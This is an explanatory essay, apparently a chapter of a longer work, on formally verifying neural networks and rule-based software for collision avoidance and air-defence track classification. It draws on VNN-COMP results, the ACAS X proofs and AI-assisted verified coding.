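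Aviation testers need only five tests to show that each condition in the missile rule can change the outcome. For the network, they could treat each hidden unit as a condition and require at least one test in which it is on and one in which it is off. Two tests could meet that requirement, if one turned all 16 units on and the other turned them all off, but they would leave thousands of regions untested.

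Even a test in every region wouldn't be enough, because the score can cross the missile threshold within a region. Tables of optimised scores have a similar problem. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) calls tests of every path through the program "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X, because most of its crucial decisions come from blending neighbouring entries in a table.

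But linear regions also make it possible to check every point in a region at once, which is better than testing points one by one. Within a region the score is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values lie at the region's edges, where a computer can calculate them.

### How a proof works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated property for every input in a given range. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, give the standard form for a network f:

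for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

P sets the range of inputs, and Q is the condition the output must meet. A program called a verifier searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample to run and examine. If it rules out every such input, they have a proof. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

The invented missile function is easy to verify because it has only one region:

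z = −7 + v + 1.5d − 0.1h − 5r

Suppose engineers want to prove that no track with a valid IFF reply scores 0.5 or more, for speeds up to 700 metres a second and descents up to 30 degrees. A score of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0, so they must show that z stays below 0. Speed and descent raise z and altitude lowers it, so the worst case is the fastest, steepest track at ground level. For that track, z = −7 + 7 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and the score is 0.38. No other track in the range scores higher, so this one calculation proves the property. If the range included descents up to 60 degrees, z could reach 4, and the worst case would be a counterexample with a score of 0.98.

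Hidden units complicate this because they switch on and off. A network might have one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. The first outputs x when x is positive, the second outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network's output is their sum, and the engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier starts by bounding each unit separately. Neither can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once, which never happens. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. When x is positive the second unit is off, and when x is negative the first is off, so the output can't exceed 1 in either half, which proves the property. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.8, the verifier would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

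In the worst case, each additional unit doubles the number of combinations to check. Sixteen units have 65,536 combinations of on and off, and 300 units have about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers can skip most of them because many units never switch within the range in question, and good bounds can settle many combinations at once. Sometimes a single unit's state makes a violation impossible, whatever the states of the others.

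Li and Li save such shortcuts and try them again after engineers compress a network. In their experiments many of the shortcuts still worked, which made the second proof much faster. This could help with a weapon whose software changes often, although a retrained network may differ too much from the old one for the shortcuts to work.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

The standard test for verifiers is an early set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the collision avoidance system. Each network has 300 hidden units, takes five numbers describing the encounter and scores five actions. It chooses the action with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, introduced a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the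 network must not choose "clear of conflict", which means no turn.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition uses 186 queries, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each. In July 2026 each verifier had 116 seconds per query. Three verifiers answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds to prove the first property for each network.

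Of the 47 failures, 39 concern a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring action when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A network that breaks this rule may order an unnecessary turn, which is less serious than steering into a collision.

A proof of all ten properties wouldn't rule out collisions either, because each query covers a single decision. The collisions that Bak and Tran found in an early version of the networks developed over a series of decisions.

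A new format for writing properties lets engineers compare a network's outputs for two different inputs. They can use it to check whether an output always moves in the same direction as an input rises. In air defence, engineers might want a steeper descent never to lower the missile score, so that crews could predict the classifier more easily. The invented missile function has this property because its weight for descent is positive. The 2026 competition included 50 queries of this general type about ACAS Xu networks, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. A network without this property can still be safe, but people will find it harder to predict.

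### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams. Eleven teams entered in 2026, with 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94 per cent. Its results on five of the tasks show where the difficulties lie:

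| Task | Parameters in largest network | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unanswered or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turns | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small images in 100 classes | 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small images, transformer networks | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

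Size alone is evidently not the main obstacle. The verifier handled every query about a network with 138 million parameters. It failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers, which are far smaller but use more complicated operations. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which round their internal values to plus or minus one.

Verifiers are themselves programs, and they sometimes give wrong results. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than the winner. No other entrant produced a counterexample for any of these queries, but false proofs would be hard to expose because the task's designers had removed most of the queries for which an attack could find one. The organisers counted ten incorrect results from ACT on other tasks. They also penalised α,β-CROWN for one answer on a task with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

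Another problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at each step. This rounding can change the answer when a score is very close to a limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) accounts for it by checking networks as ordinary C programs. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

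Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it may be less accurate. The competition report describes image classifiers trained to keep the same label when every colour value in an image changes slightly. One network, built to withstand changes of 2 steps on a 255-step scale, labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly. For 66 per cent, the verifier could also prove that no change of that size would alter the label. For a similar network built to withstand 8 steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent. Weapon designers could therefore have to choose between the more accurate classifier and the one they can prove more about.

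Proofs about networks are also difficult to fit into proofs about the software around them. Daggitt (2026) warned in a talk that a proof assistant, a program that helps people construct and check proofs, may crash when someone merely writes a network down in it.

### Proofs about the ACAS X table

Jeannin and colleagues checked the airliner version of ACAS X while its designers were still developing it. That version used a table of optimised scores, but their method would also work for a network, because it separates the physics of avoiding a collision from the software that chooses an advisory.

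They first worked out when each advisory is safe. A near collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose both are flying level at the same height, and one pilot immediately obeys an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. At the acceleration the researchers assumed, a quarter of gravity, the climbing aircraft reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds, after gaining 39 feet. It passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the other aircraft is more than 5.6 seconds away from coming within 500 feet horizontally.

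The researchers wrote such conditions as formulas for every combination of heights and speeds, and proved them correct with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. They then compared the formulas with the advisory ACAS X gave at each of 648,591,384,375 points. With a three-second delay before the pilot responded, about 97.7 per cent of the points were either safe or ones where no advisory could help. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, ACAS X gave an advisory that the researchers could not prove safe, although a provably safe one existed.

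In one of these cases, one aircraft would have climbed safely through the other's altitude. ACAS X told the climbing pilot to stop climbing, which put the two aircraft on course for a near collision about 20 seconds later. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of the time to closest approach, and the designers began improving it.

Many of the 15 billion cases were probably not dangerous. The researchers assumed that a pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X would often have corrected it later. They also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight and had no collision avoidance system, and they left out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight. They hadn't yet checked the situations between the points, where blending neighbouring entries can produce an advisory that isn't the best at any of them.

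The safety formulas don't depend on a particular version of the table, so engineers can use the same ones to check the next version. They could also put the formulas on the aircraft as a runtime monitor, an option Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the designers.

### Nobody can define a friendly aircraft in radar data

Jeannin and colleagues note that collision avoidance is a popular subject for proofs because it has a "very clear specification", the absence of collision, which engineers can express in feet and seconds. Track classification has no equivalent. A person can follow the rule "If this is a friendly aircraft, don't label it a missile", but a verifier needs P as a condition on the numbers that enter the network. A condition that all friendly aircraft meet on radar and no missile does would itself be a perfect classifier, and nobody knows how to write one.

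Most image tasks in the competition avoid this problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. The verifier then tries to prove that no small change to the picture alters the network's label. In one task, for an indoor robot, the changes correspond to camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof limits what an enemy could achieve with tiny alterations to a known example, but it doesn't cover a new aircraft or an unfamiliar angle.

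Proofs around many examples could in principle cover every input. For a classifier that uses only speed, altitude and descent angle, engineers might divide the likely tracks into boxes 10 metres a second, 200 metres and 2 degrees wide. Covering speeds from 100 to 800 metres a second, altitudes up to 15 kilometres and descents up to 60 degrees would take 157,500 boxes. One computer could check them in five and a half days at three seconds each. But somebody would have to supply the right label for every box, and some boxes have no single right label, because a friendly jet in a steep dive can pass through the same box as a slow missile.

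The number of boxes is also unmanageable with raw sensor data. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. Dividing each value's range in half would create 2^3072 boxes, a number with 925 digits.

Another approach replaces the raw image with a few meaningful numbers. In one competition task, one network estimates the distance to a vehicle from a picture, and a second network generates that picture from the true distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier takes the two networks together and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for every picture generated from a small range of those five numbers. In 2026 the best verifiers settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12.

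Engineers could build a similar generator for radar echoes. The proof would apply to all the echoes the generator could produce, but not necessarily to those a real radar receives. If the generator left out ghost tracks, the gap would be as serious as in a simulator used for testing.

Engineers can still prove useful partial properties of a track classifier, such as that a valid IFF reply always blocks the missile label, or that an object too slow to be a ballistic missile never receives it. Each of these properties is a hand-written rule in another form. Such rules can prevent errors in clear cases, but nobody has a rule to prove for ambiguous cases like the Tornado's.

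### When AI writes the rules and the proofs

People who argue for trained functions usually compare them with rules that people write and patch by hand. By 2026 AI tools could write much of that code, and sometimes a proof that it was correct. Karpathy, who had promoted trained functions as Software 2.0, also coined "vibe coding" for describing a program in ordinary language and accepting an AI model's code with little or no review.

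Vibe coding alone is a poor way to make weapon software. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that the resulting code lacks the evidence required by safety standards such as DO-178C, which covers aviation software. It proposes passing the code through a chain of modelling and verification tools before anyone relies on it.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested a stricter method. They gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do, and asked for code with a proof that a computer could check. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs. The rates were 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. On an earlier test that involved only verifying Dafny programs, success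 had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The models of late 2026 are more capable than those tested in this study.

A proof checker lets developers use an unreliable author, such as an AI agent. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) lists "makes stuff up" as the weakness of AI agents, but a sound checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. Reviewers then need to read the specification carefully, but can worry much less about the code.

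For a missile classifier with 200 rules, the specification might require that:

- every track receive exactly one label
- a valid IFF reply always block the missile label
- a new exception change no labels outside the range of tracks that prompted it

The last requirement would deal with the "unanticipated ripples" that followed a change to TCAS. An AI model could rewrite the rules as often as needed, and the checker would reject any version with such side effects. This weakens one of the best arguments for a trained function, that people can no longer maintain the rules it would replace.

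Formal verification doesn't help with a bad specification. A program that labels every track an aircraft would meet all three requirements but never stop a missile. A proof that Patriot's software followed its missile criteria would not have saved the Tornado, because the criteria were too broad. Vojdani says the main weakness of formal verification is the high cost of modelling, and for a track classifier much of that cost would come from deciding what the rules should be.

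AI models can write and verify conventional software, and they can also write programs good enough to check trained networks. Stanley Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition. Bak, who also co-wrote the competition report, had no proof that Vibecheck's own code was correct, but the organisers recorded no incorrect results from it.

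The trained function keeps its advantage when people have plenty of labelled examples but can't say what distinguishes one class from another, as with raw radar echoes or images. Its advantage is smaller when the inputs are a few measurements such as speed, altitude and rate of descent, because an AI model could propose rules for those from the same labelled tracks and prove that the rules don't conflict. Engineers would still need statistical tests to find out how often the trained function or the rules mislabel a friendly jet.
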